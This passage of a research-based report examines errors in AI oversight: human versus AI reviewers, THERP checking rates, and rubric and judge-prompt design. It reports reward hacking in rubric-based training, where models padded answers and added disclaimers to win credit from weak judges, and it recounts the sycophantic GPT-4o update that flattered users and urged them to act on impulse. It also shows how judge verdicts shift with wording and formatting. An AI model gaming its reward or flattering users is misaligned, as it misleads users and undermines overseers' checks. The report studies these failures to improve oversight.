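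In the first round, which gives a baseline for the experts working alone, the median expert's scores were on average 0.87 points from the experts' consensus, and the best expert's were 0.58 points from it. The overseer's scores were on average 0.85 points from it. The comparison slightly favors the experts, because they helped to form the consensus. Replacing a typical expert with this overseer would therefore have changed the average size of the errors very little.

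However, the kind of error would have changed. The experts' scores for the same video and criterion had a standard deviation of about one point, and averaging several experts would reduce that scatter. The overseer consistently scored too high compared with a standard set by one of the researchers, by 0.67 points on criteria that depended on the picture and 0.24 points on the others.

The experts also shared blind spots. In one biology video, the narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they did not know enough to judge it. The overseer flagged the mistake. A company that used the experts' consensus as its standard would have marked the overseer's correct finding as an error.

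After the experts saw the overseer's scores, their agreement with one another rose from 0.38 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This rise does not show that they became more accurate, because twelve people who see the same score will tend to move toward it whether or not it is right. Dong and colleagues nevertheless count it as a benefit. The experts' average error did fall, by 0.14 points against the researcher's standard and by 0.05 to 0.10 against standards that made no use of the AI's comments. No group scored the videos a second time without the overseer, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

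### The THERP figures for checking

Safety engineers who lack data of their own often turn to published tables. The best known come from THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, a method of human reliability analysis developed for nuclear plants. In a 1980 draft of its handbook, Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, estimate how often a person who checks someone else's work will fail to detect an error:

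| Kind of check | Chance of missing an error |
|---|---:|
| Routine check with a checklist or written procedure | 0.10 |
| Routine check without written materials | 0.20 |
| Special, one-off check, such as a supervisor watching a novice | 0.05 |
| Hands-on check that involves taking measurements | 0.01 |
| Second person to check a routine task | 0.50 |

The handbook gives wide ranges around these numbers, from 0.05 to 0.5 for a routine check with written materials and from 0.10 to 0.9 for one without them. The figure for the second checker is high because the two checks are not independent. Someone who knows that a colleague has already looked does not expect to find anything. The probability that two successive checkers with a checklist both miss an error is 0.10 × 0.50, or 0.05. It would be 0.01 if they were independent and equally good. Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to give no credit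 for a third checker on a routine task.

They had no objective data on people who check work in nuclear plants. They relied on their experience in weapons production and on studies of industrial inspectors, who caught between 30% and 90% of defects. The inspectors did worst when defects were rare, at 1% or less, and when they had to look for several kinds at once. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, confirm that most of the handbook's estimates are extrapolations from other work and that its ranges are based on judgment.

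The figures also assume that the checker can see whether something is wrong without having to interpret it. That is reasonable for someone checking that a valve is open, but not for a reviewer deciding whether advice about ibuprofen is safe. Dong and colleagues' experts missed 56% of planted errors, more than five times the handbook's figure for a routine check with a checklist. A company that assumed its reviewers missed only 10% could badly underestimate their errors and reject an AI overseer that would have done better.

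The handbook is more useful for comparing ways of checking. Swain and Guttmann estimate that a person on an inspection round who ticks off each item while looking at it has a 0.01 probability of missing a fault. If the person looks at several items and then ticks them all off, the probability rises to 0.1. They guess that people misuse checklists in this way half the time, and note that some readers of the draft thought even that was too optimistic. A reviewer who reads a whole answer and then fills in ten rubric scores from memory is doing much the same thing.

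Organizations tend to trust human checks more than the evidence justifies. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018) describes a review for a British nuclear operator in which two-person checks had become habitual. Staff assumed that the other person would spot any error, hurried when they felt short of time, and hesitated to question someone senior. Two of these pressures apply directly to a person who audits an AI overseer, because the overseer has already made a judgment that is usually right.

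Better overseers may make the auditor's job harder. In Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that the rarer an AI system's errors become, the more an organization has to pay people to stay vigilant. Their argument is about incentives and includes no miss rates, but it agrees with what Swain and Guttmann report about rare defects. Experts caught 44% of the altered scores when more than a quarter had been altered, so someone auditing an overseer that errs once in a thousand verdicts could catch a smaller share.

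### The tasks that people still have to do

Auditing is only one of the jobs left to people. The table below lists ten tasks in building and running an AI overseer, using the health chatbot as the example. Its estimates of reach and visibility are based on how overseers work, not on counts of actual incidents.

| Task | Typical mistake | Cases affected | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the purpose | Asking for accurate answers when the company also needs safe ones | Every answer that is accurate but unsafe | Users or safety staff, probably after harm |
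| Write the criteria | Turning a rule of thumb into a rule without exceptions | Every answer to which an exception applies | A specialist who reads the rubric with odd cases in mind |
| Set weights and thresholds | Setting the pass mark too low | Answers that score between the wrong mark and the right one | Someone who reads borderline answers |
| Write the judge prompt | Leaving out something the reviewers all knew, such as who the users are | Every verdict that depends on it | A newcomer who tries to judge answers from the prompt alone |
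| Choose the judge model | Picking a model that is lenient on one type of content | Most answers with that content | Someone who compares its scores with careful human labels |
| Write the code | Cutting off part of the reference material | Every answer that needs the missing part | An engineer who reads what the model actually received |
| Decide which cases are covered | Checking only answers in English | Every answer in another language | Users, since the overseer's logs contain no trace of these answers |
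| Label a validation set | Using labelers who share the rubric author's false belief | None directly, but the errors it hides stay in use | An outside expert who labels the answers without seeing the rubric |
| Answer alerts | Dismissing a real problem as a false alarm | One answer, or all of them if the alert concerned the overseer itself | A colleague who rechecks dismissed alerts |
| Update everything | Changing the guideline but not the rubric | Every answer on that subject since the change | Someone who compares the two documents, which may be nobody's job |

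The number of verdicts that a wrong pass mark changes, for example, depends on how many answers score near it. If a company handles 10,000 answers a day and 400 of them score between 0.6 and 0.7, setting the pass mark at 0.6 when it should be 0.7 wrongly passes up to 400 answers a day and leaves the other 9,600 verdicts unchanged.

Some of these tasks existed before the automated overseer, so a mistake in the purpose, the guidelines or the choice of answers should count as displaced error only if human reviewers used to correct for it. Mistakes in the judge prompt, the choice of model and the grading code are easier to classify because those tasks are new.

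Swain and Guttmann roughly estimate that someone writing instructions has a 0.003 chance of leaving out each intended item, and the same chance of making an error in each item included. If such slips are independent, a 20-line rubric has about an 11% chance of containing at least one. But Swain and Guttmann say they cannot estimate how often writers fail to foresee a situation, the kind of mistake that leaves a rule without the exceptions it needs. A low count of slips is therefore weak evidence that a rubric is sound.

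Mistakes in what the overseer receives can do as much damage as mistakes in the rubric. Dong and colleagues removed parts of their overseer to see what each contributed. Without the description of the intended learner, its average error on the criteria about suiting that learner rose from 0.42 to 0.90 points. When it received only a transcript instead of the video, its average error across all criteria rose from 0.55 to 1.07. An engineer who left out the same inputs by accident would have got similar results and seen no sign of a fault, because the overseer would still have scored every criterion.

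Choosing which criteria to check also takes judgment. Dong and colleagues began with 24 criteria and kept 10 for their main study, partly because the overseer had given nearly every video in a pilot set top marks on several of the others. Dropping those criteria makes sense in an experiment that needs to tell videos apart. In a company, however, uniformly high marks could mean either that the answers are good or that the judge model fails to detect their faults, and dropping the criterion removes the chance to find out which.

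A validation set, a collection of answers with trusted labels, is supposed to catch mistakes in all the other tasks, but it can't catch a mistake that its labels share. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the NRC (Kelly and Boring, 2009), includes a medical example. In 1991 a physicist preparing a cancer patient's radiation treatment picked up another patient's chart and programmed the machine from it. The physicist and a doctor then compared the machine's printout with the same chart, so the two matched. They discovered the mistake only after treatment had begun, when an observer asked how long it would take and they gave different answers. Similarly, if labelers work from the rubric they are supposed to be testing, their labels can agree with it even where it is wrong.

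Another case in the course concerns an alarm that staff dismissed. In 1992 staff at a clinic were treating an 82-year-old woman with a small radioactive source, and gave up after having trouble placing it in one of five catheters. At some point during the attempts, a radiation monitor in the room began flashing. Three technologists and the physician knew about the alarm, but they assumed the monitor was faulty and reset it. Nobody used the portable meter, which would have shown whether the alarm was real. The patient went back to her nursing home with the source still inside her, and it stayed in her body for almost four days. She died the day after it came out, and the NRC's medical consultant judged the radiation a probable contributing cause.

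The monitor had worked, so better detection would not have saved her. The staff needed a rule requiring a second measurement before they reset the alarm. Someone who gets alerts from an AI overseer is in a similar position, particularly if most earlier alerts were false. A company should therefore count wrongly dismissed alerts as errors of the new system, even when the overseer's verdict was correct.

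Updating is the easiest task to forget, because it has no natural deadline. Swain and Guttmann describe a study of five nuclear plants, none of which had a systematic way to identify the procedures that needed revision after a change. Staff relied on memory, and some kept using personal copies of old procedures. Among the 37 nuclear events discussed earlier, Kelly and Boring list nine latent errors from inadequate testing after maintenance and five from the testing of design changes. An engineer who reuses an old judge prompt from a private file after the company has changed its medical guideline makes the same kind of mistake as the staff who used old procedures, and the resulting scores will look normal.

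## Errors in rubrics and written standards

A faulty rubric does more harm when a company trains a model on it than when the company only uses it to check answers. Checking with a faulty rubric leads to misjudged answers, but it doesn't change what the model writes. In reinforcement learning, the model also adapts to the rubric and can learn to write answers that score well for reasons the rubric's author never considered, which researchers call reward hacking.

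### How verdicts become a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward in a common way. Each criterion has a weight w, which is positive if it describes something a good answer does and negative if it describes something a good answer avoids. The judge model gives a verdict g for each criterion, 1 if the description fits the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is then

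R = [ Σ w·g over the positive criteria + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over the negative criteria ] ÷ Σ |w| over all criteria

An answer earns the weight of a positive criterion by meeting it and the weight of a negative criterion by avoiding what it describes. Dividing the earned weight by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

Suppose a rubric for the ibuprofen question has three criteria. One answer says that a normal dose is fine but that the user should watch for bruising, nosebleeds and black stools, and speak to a pharmacist if worried. Another says only that the combination can cause serious bleeding, so the user should ask a pharmacist for a different painkiller.

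| Criterion | Weight | Thorough false answer | Short true answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lists at least three signs of bleeding | +4 | 4 | 0 |
| Tells the user to speak to a pharmacist or doctor | +3 | 3 | 3 |
| Contains a medically incorrect statement | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Reward | | 7/10 = 0.7 | 6/10 = 0.6 |

The false answer wins even though the judge model got all six verdicts right, so a better judge would give the same result. The author made a specification error by setting the penalty for a false statement below the four points that the list of symptoms earns. An empty reply would also get 0.3, just for containing nothing false.

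Some teams use a different formula. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading framework, subtracts penalties from credits, divides by the sum of the positive weights alone, and sets negative results to zero. The false answer then gets 4/7 and the true one 3/7, so the false answer still ranks higher. An empty reply gets zero, which is an improvement. But once an answer's penalties equal its credits, further errors don't lower its score.

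### Telling a weak judge from a bad rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI designed an experiment to separate mistakes in applying a rubric from faults in the rubric itself. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field they trained it twice, once with a weak judge model, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same. A reference panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the answers but did not influence the training.

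To find faults in the judge, the researchers compared its verdicts with the panel's on the same answers and criteria. Every 25 training steps, they also took the criteria the judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
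| Verdicts giving credit that the panel refused, medicine | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Verdicts giving credit that the panel refused, science | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The figure starts at 39%, although the judge gives undeserved credit in only a tenth of its verdicts, probably because the verdicts that change from one check to the next include many borderline cases, on which a weak judge errs most. Verdicts on criteria that an answer plainly meets or misses seldom change. The increase is more informative than the starting level because it shows that a growing share of the model's new credit came from the judge's mistakes.

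With the weak judge, the training reward kept climbing after the panel's reward had leveled off. The model trained with the weak judge also stopped improving on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then slipped to 0.277, while the strong-judge model finished at 0.316. When the researchers repeated the weak-judge medical run with models two and four times as large, the rejected share again rose by about 25 points.

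Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several requirements and the judge credited it when the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited content that was not in the answer, and in 29% it accepted content that was only roughly on topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same.

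Rubric authors could have prevented some of these errors, for example by splitting a criterion with two requirements into two criteria. They also need to know how the judge will interpret their wording. In this experiment, every judge's grading prompt included a rule that one item is enough if a criterion gives a list after "such as" or "including". If an author wrote "names the warning signs, including black stools and vomiting blood" and wanted both, a response that named only one would still have received full credit.

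### When the judge follows the rubric

To find faults in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the model before and after this training, using the medical run with the strong judge. When the panel models followed the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. Without a rubric, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. Both methods produced a clear winner on 432 questions, and on 304 of those the panel favored the trained model when it used the rubric and the original when it didn't.

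Without the rubric, the panel rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale. But it rated them lower for factual correctness (by 0.85 points), relevance (1.10), conciseness (2.91) and overall (1.02). The answers had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

Overall quality fell more with the weak judge than with the strong one, by 2.26 points versus 0.95 in medicine and 1.65 versus 0.31 in science. Using the strong judge therefore eliminated more than half of the loss in medicine and about four-fifths in science. The rubrics did not cause all of the remaining loss, because even the strong judge gave some undeserved credit.

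Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics did harm because they mostly reward an answer for what it includes. A language model classified 12,956 criteria from 500 of the rubrics. Criteria that an answer meets by including a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature had 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require it to be correct throughout or to leave something out had 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The largest increase, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers, which are among the easiest things to add to an answer.

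Presence criteria check accuracy to some extent. About half of the total weight was for making a specific statement, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, and an answer has to get the fact right to earn that credit. But it loses little by adding false statements around the true one, because an author can list the facts an answer should contain but not every possible error. Swain and Guttmann could not estimate failures of this kind in written procedures either.

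Whether this is displaced human error depends on who wrote the rubrics. These came from RubricHub, a collection that language models generated from reference answers. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives an example of another gap in machine-written rubrics, in which a criterion left the meaning of "convergence" so vague that an answer could describe the concept wrongly and still get full reward. People chose to use generated rubrics, but they did not write the faulty criteria.

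Physicians' rubrics had the same bias to a lesser degree. In HealthBench, presence criteria had 76.1% of the weight and the others 22.5%. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions. On 33% of the questions with clear winners, the trained model scored higher on the rubric but the rubric-free judges preferred the original, down from 70% in the earlier comparison. Overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. The two comparisons also used different questions, so the better balance of the physicians' rubrics may not fully explain the difference in results.

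All of these results depend on models judging models. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against pass-or-fail labels from medical and science experts, and its members scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure that weights passes and fails equally. But that check used different rubrics and answers from older models. No clinicians compared the trained model's answers with the original's.

The rubric-free judges also had a written standard, in their prompt. Under that standard, an answer with many items, several of them wrong, should score lower than a short and fully accurate one. The factual rating also depended on the number of errors, with the lowest mark for five or more. Long answers do badly on such a scale even if the share of their claims that are false is no higher. In a further analysis, as the trained model met more presence criteria on a question, its answer tended to contain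 more false claims, but the share of its claims that were false hardly changed. A patient may well be better off with the shorter answer, but somebody had to decide that and write it into the prompt. The experiment is strong evidence that the rubrics rewarded something different from the standard in the rubric-free prompt, and weaker evidence that patients would have been worse off.

Training on a rubric does not always produce padding. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), models trained on reusable health criteria gave shorter answers, averaging 364 tokens (word fragments), compared with 683 for the original model and 425 for a model trained on human-written rubrics.

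### The same criteria, combined differently

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem mostly to adding up rubric points, and disputes the explanation that the rubrics left too much out. When the reward is a sum, an answer can miss the one thing that matters and make up the points elsewhere, as the false ibuprofen answer does.

The study trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on medical rubrics from the same RubricHub collection, then measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage was the model's score on the detailed criteria for each case, the usual measure in published work. Appropriateness was its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria about whether the answer got the main decision right, for example by stating clearly that the patient needs emergency care. Training on the ordinary sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but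 lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in verbose text.

The researchers then changed how the reward combined the criteria. In one version, they sorted the criteria into groups, and an answer received a group's weight only if it met every criterion in that group. In another, the judge read the whole list and gave a single score. Their method, ProRubric, rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause, which names a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit for the whole group.

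| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points without changing the wording of the criteria. Other remedies helped much less. Answers that were 42% shorter scored 27.1 for appropriateness, and reweighting the rubric gave 25.3. The training material did not cause the loss, since a model trained to imitate the collection's sample answers scored 66.3.

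The researchers could see the problem before training by editing the original model's answers to 300 cases and measuring how the summed reward changed. Mentioning a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Adding a risky and unnecessary medical test did not lower it.

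A rubric's author can also group the criteria badly. In the ibuprofen rubric, suppose the author puts the pharmacist criterion and the false-statement criterion in one group, worth 6 points, and leaves the list of symptoms on its own. The false answer then gets 0.4 and the true one gets 0.6, which is the right order. If the author instead groups the list of symptoms with the false-statement criterion, both answers get 0.3. If all three criteria are in one group, both get zero, so training doesn't favor either answer. The study had this last problem when it merged every group into one. In about two-thirds of the sets of answers it compared during training, all the answers got identical rewards.

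The two explanations are compatible. When scores are summed, an answer can make up for a serious failure only if the rubric contains easy ways to earn points or lacks an adequate penalty for the failure. ProRubric's failure clauses supply some of the missing penalties. Removing the clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, though that is within the variation between training runs. The rule for combining criteria is also part of the specification, so an error in it is a specification error even if every line of the rubric is sound.

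Even with ProRubric, appropriateness was 17.3 points below the original model's. In science, the ordinary sum lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points. Grouping the unchanged criteria recovered about 3 of those points, and ProRubric recovered 7.5. In writing, the ordinary sum raised appropriateness by 16 points, and the study has no firm explanation for the difference.

The study also gives a reason to be careful with rubric-free judges. In medicine, both models that judged without a rubric preferred the original model's answers. In science, one preferred the original in about 1% of comparisons and the other in about 90%, so a team that relied on a single judge could reach either conclusion. The three judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical comparison agreed with one another.

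Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object to the sum for another reason: answers with quite different strengths can get the same total. They borrow a method from educational testing that estimates an answer's quality from which criteria it met, allowing for how hard each criterion is and how well it separates good answers from bad ones. With this method, the share of criteria a model met was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the ordinary sum. But this figure measures coverage, so it cannot show whether the answers also became more appropriate.

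### Rewriting criteria during training

Loose wording can lead a judge to credit an answer that doesn't meet the rubric's requirement. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric required the answer to ask where the patient lived. The model's answer mentioned only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gave it the credit. Fan and Yoon suggest that the wording "considers the patient's location" invites this mistake, while "asks for the patient's location" doesn't.

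To find out how often judges credit missing content, researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit on a criterion and had a language model delete the content that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so 69.8% of the time. When the researchers instead deleted general remarks and kept the required content, the two judges gave credit 93.1% and 95.0% of the time. Removing the required content therefore lowered the rate, but far less than it should have. Clearer criteria would help with only part of this problem, because a judge can credit missing content even when the wording is clear.

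Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, alternates between training the model and revising the rubric. After each stage, a language model reviews the trained model's current answers and proposes clearer wording for a criterion. MetaRubric adopts the change only if it brings verdicts on separate answers closer to a reference panel's and another review finds that the requirement is unchanged. It also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model keeps failing, within limits that stop a minor criterion from outweighing an essential one. During training, the judge gives credit only after confirming that the required content is present and supported.

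In one run, MetaRubric revised 45.2% of the 10,448 physician-written HealthBench criteria. This figure is not an error rate, because it includes changes to a label that records how a criterion depends on the facts of the case, and the revisions had to keep the physicians' meaning. Another physician might have understood many of the original criteria. If so, the fault appeared only when a machine read them, which makes it a good candidate for displaced error. The study did not test this by giving the original criteria to human reviewers.

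MetaRubric did improve results. On the accuracy part of HealthBench's hardest questions, Qwen3-4B scored 8.8 before training, 10.6 after ordinary training with a fixed rubric, and 13.0 with MetaRubric. Fan and Yoon then trained the original model again, using MetaRubric's final rubric throughout. It scored 9.0, less than with ordinary training on the original rubric, and recovered 5.0% of the full method's gain. On a test with dental X-rays, the final rubric recovered 20.7% of the gain.

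Fan and Yoon infer that the order of revisions matters, because a rubric suited to the model's late errors may work poorly for its early ones. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences could be due to chance. But the revisions evidently did not produce a document that another team could adopt unchanged. MetaRubric also can't fix a requirement that was wrong from the start. It would preserve the criterion that a user with crushing chest pain should consult a doctor before doing anything, and perhaps make it clearer.

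### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can have a sound written standard and still train a model to violate it. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy.

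OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. Staff decide how much each signal counts, much as a rubric author sets weights. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. A shorter statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, adds that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

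Results from OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good before the launch, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to launch tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update beforehand also seemed to like it. Such trials rely on measures like thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so OpenAI was checking the new reward partly with the same kind of approval it had just begun to reward. If users approve of flattery, both the training and the trial will mistakenly favor it.

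Some of the experienced staff who try out every new model before launch did notice a problem, reporting that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The company went with the favorable numbers over these impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI made specification errors in the reward weights and the choice of tests, and its managers then made a poor decision despite a warning. The users who gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings were also human reviewers with a known liking for agreeable answers, so human error did not simply move into the specification. Training spread their bias to conversations they had never rated. OpenAI does not report how much more sycophantic the model became or how many testers had doubts, and all the evidence about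 causes comes from the company.

The errors spread widely because about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI corrected them quickly. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and promised to let testers' impressions block a launch even when the metrics look good.

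### Correcting a standard once for every case

Supporters of automated oversight can fairly reply that a company can inspect a written rubric and correct it once for every case, unlike a standard that exists only in a reviewer's head.

Some evidence supports this reply. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted known defects in rubrics written by experts. They could tell which defect they had planted by measuring the rubric itself, rather than how well a model performed with it. However, they planted only one defect at a time, and real rubrics tend to have several overlapping ones. Rao and Callison-Burch's framework makes the weights and the method of combining them explicit, and requires the judge to give a reason for each verdict, so a team can trace a bad score to a particular line. Rao and Callison-Burch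 warn that these reasons may be rationalizations after the fact.

Some omissions in a rubric become visible only when a person looks at answers. *RubricCraft* (2026), which describes a system for repairing rubrics, gives an example in which three attempts at a spreadsheet task all put the right totals in a new column. All three pass the two criteria about totals, but one uses formulas, which will update if the data change, and another has the totals pasted in as fixed numbers. No criterion covers this difference, and a person would probably not think of it without comparing the attempts.

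For *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners set up automated checks for a language model that extracted names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift and concluded that people cannot settle the criteria completely before judging some outputs.

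Drift can improve a standard or weaken it. Two of the practitioners began with the rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke it, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. They may have realized that their rule was too strict, or they may have lowered the standard to what the model could do. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), a later study with experts and lay users, raised the same doubt about how much people's criteria change and how much they are just reacting to the particular outputs in front of them. MetaRubric's rule that a revision must keep the original requirement guards against lowering the standard, but it also prevents people from loosening a rule that is too strict.

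A human reviewer who meets an unforeseen case can revise the standard immediately, but the revision may never reach colleagues, and it can make old verdicts inconsistent with new ones. In a study by Shankar and colleagues, one practitioner twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, only to be consistent with earlier grades.

Correcting a rubric may also fail to correct the verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a language model to reverse the meaning of criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations, leaving the answers unchanged. A judge that followed the criteria should have reversed its verdict every time, but judges from two families of open models, Gemma and LLaMA, did so in only 16.8% and 32.2% of pairs, respectively. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, and stronger judges may do better. But if a judge responds so little to its criteria, a company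 that corrects a line of the rubric should rerun the stored cases to see whether the verdicts change.

Some apparent faults in a rubric are not faults. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a search for cases in which a rubric rewarded the worse of two answers more highly. A language model regraded the pairs, and in 17% of them it did not rate the supposedly better answer higher, so the rubric's ranking was defensible. A team that rewrote its rubric after every such case would sometimes introduce an error into a sound part of it.

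## Errors in judge prompts and the choice of judge model

Two companies can use the same rubric and still get different verdicts on the same answer. The verdict can change with how they phrase the judge prompt, what else they show the judge model, or which model they pick, even though these choices can look like matters of taste or cost.

### Asking the same question in different words

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how often rewording a question changes a judge model's verdict. The researchers tested 25 models on 880 items that people had already labeled. One pair of prompts was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", both requiring a yes or no. Models sometimes give different verdicts when given the same prompt twice, so the researchers also repeated prompts unchanged and counted only the disagreement beyond what repetition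 produced.

Rewording the prompt lowered agreement by 18 percentage points when the models rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. The drop was 6 points for judging whether a statement was accurate, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses, and 3 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. Models differed a great deal. A small Llama 3 model repeated all its coherence ratings when the prompt stayed the same, but only 67% of them after rewording. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated 90% of its ratings with the same prompt and 84% after rewording.

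Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried five wordings of each judge prompt and found a larger effect. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.89 when they repeated a prompt unchanged. Across the five wordings, it averaged 0.40 in their breakdown by model and task, and was 0.24 overall. Some of the changed verdicts may have been reasonable, since one prompt asked whether a reply was understandable and another whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend", which is arguably a higher standard.

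Wording affects human reviewers too. Subasic and colleagues gave the same reworded instructions to ten annotators, whose agreement was 0.80. They also cite earlier studies in which rewording guidelines lowered human agreement by about 0.1. People therefore seem less sensitive to wording than judge models are. The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers rescaled the human figures from 0 to 1 and may not have done the same for the models.

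Subasic and colleagues compared five judge prompts and found no wording that a careful author could rely on as the best. On three sets of answers with human scores, the prompts' correlations with those scores differed by no more than 0.02, even though the prompts often produced different verdicts on individual answers. A team that checks only the correlation could approve any of the five without learning that many individual verdicts depend on the phrasing. This dependence may not matter for a monthly average, but it does when each verdict decides whether a user sees an answer.

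Wording can also change which model appears to be best. On one set of factual questions, GPT-4o ranked from first to third among four models depending on the wording, and Qwen3.6-Plus ranked from first to fourth. On one set of open-ended conversations, the ranking never changed.

Averaging the verdicts from all five wordings raised the correlation with human scores to about 0.54, from between 0.42 and 0.49. Another method reached up to 0.63, but it counted only answers on which more than half of the wordings agreed, so it left out many of the hard cases.

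Particular words in a criterion may bias a judge's verdict. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a program can predict the verdict well above chance from the criterion alone, without the answer. Criteria containing negation words tended to get negative verdicts. An author who changes "is accurate" to "contains no errors" may therefore lower scores without meaning to.

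People who test judge prompts make mistakes as well. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version of their benchmark after review. One of its prompts reversed the meaning of yes and no, which made every judge look inconsistent. In every comparison of two answers, the correct one came first, so a model that always chose the first answer looked perfect. When they rebuilt the benchmark, they found more faults, each of which had passed every check not specifically designed to detect it.

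### Changing the answer's appearance

The Judge Reliability Harness, free software that Dev and colleagues built at the research organization RAND, changes the answer being judged and keeps the judge prompt the same. It adds blank lines, spaces or indentation, paraphrases the text, or changes its length, none of which should affect the verdict. It also rewrites answers so that the correct verdict reverses, and submits some answers several times unchanged.

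Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. The table shows the share of verdicts that matched the expected verdict, averaged over the four models.

| Change to the answer | Student essays, scored 1 to 6 | Harmful content (HarmBench) | Security misuse (FORTRESS) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None, submitted again | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Spacing (three tests) | 35–53% | 50–62% | 73–83% |
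| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Longer version | 43% | 77% | 65% |
| Correct verdict reversed | not tested | 63% | 50% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting disturbs judges more than paraphrasing does. The top row weakens that conclusion for essays because the judges matched the expected score only 38% of the time when nothing had changed. A judge could therefore fail a spacing test without reacting to the spacing. Spacing does seem to have done some harm on HarmBench, but paraphrasing did more harm on FORTRESS. Each test used only about ten to sixteen answers, so a few different verdicts could change the ranking.

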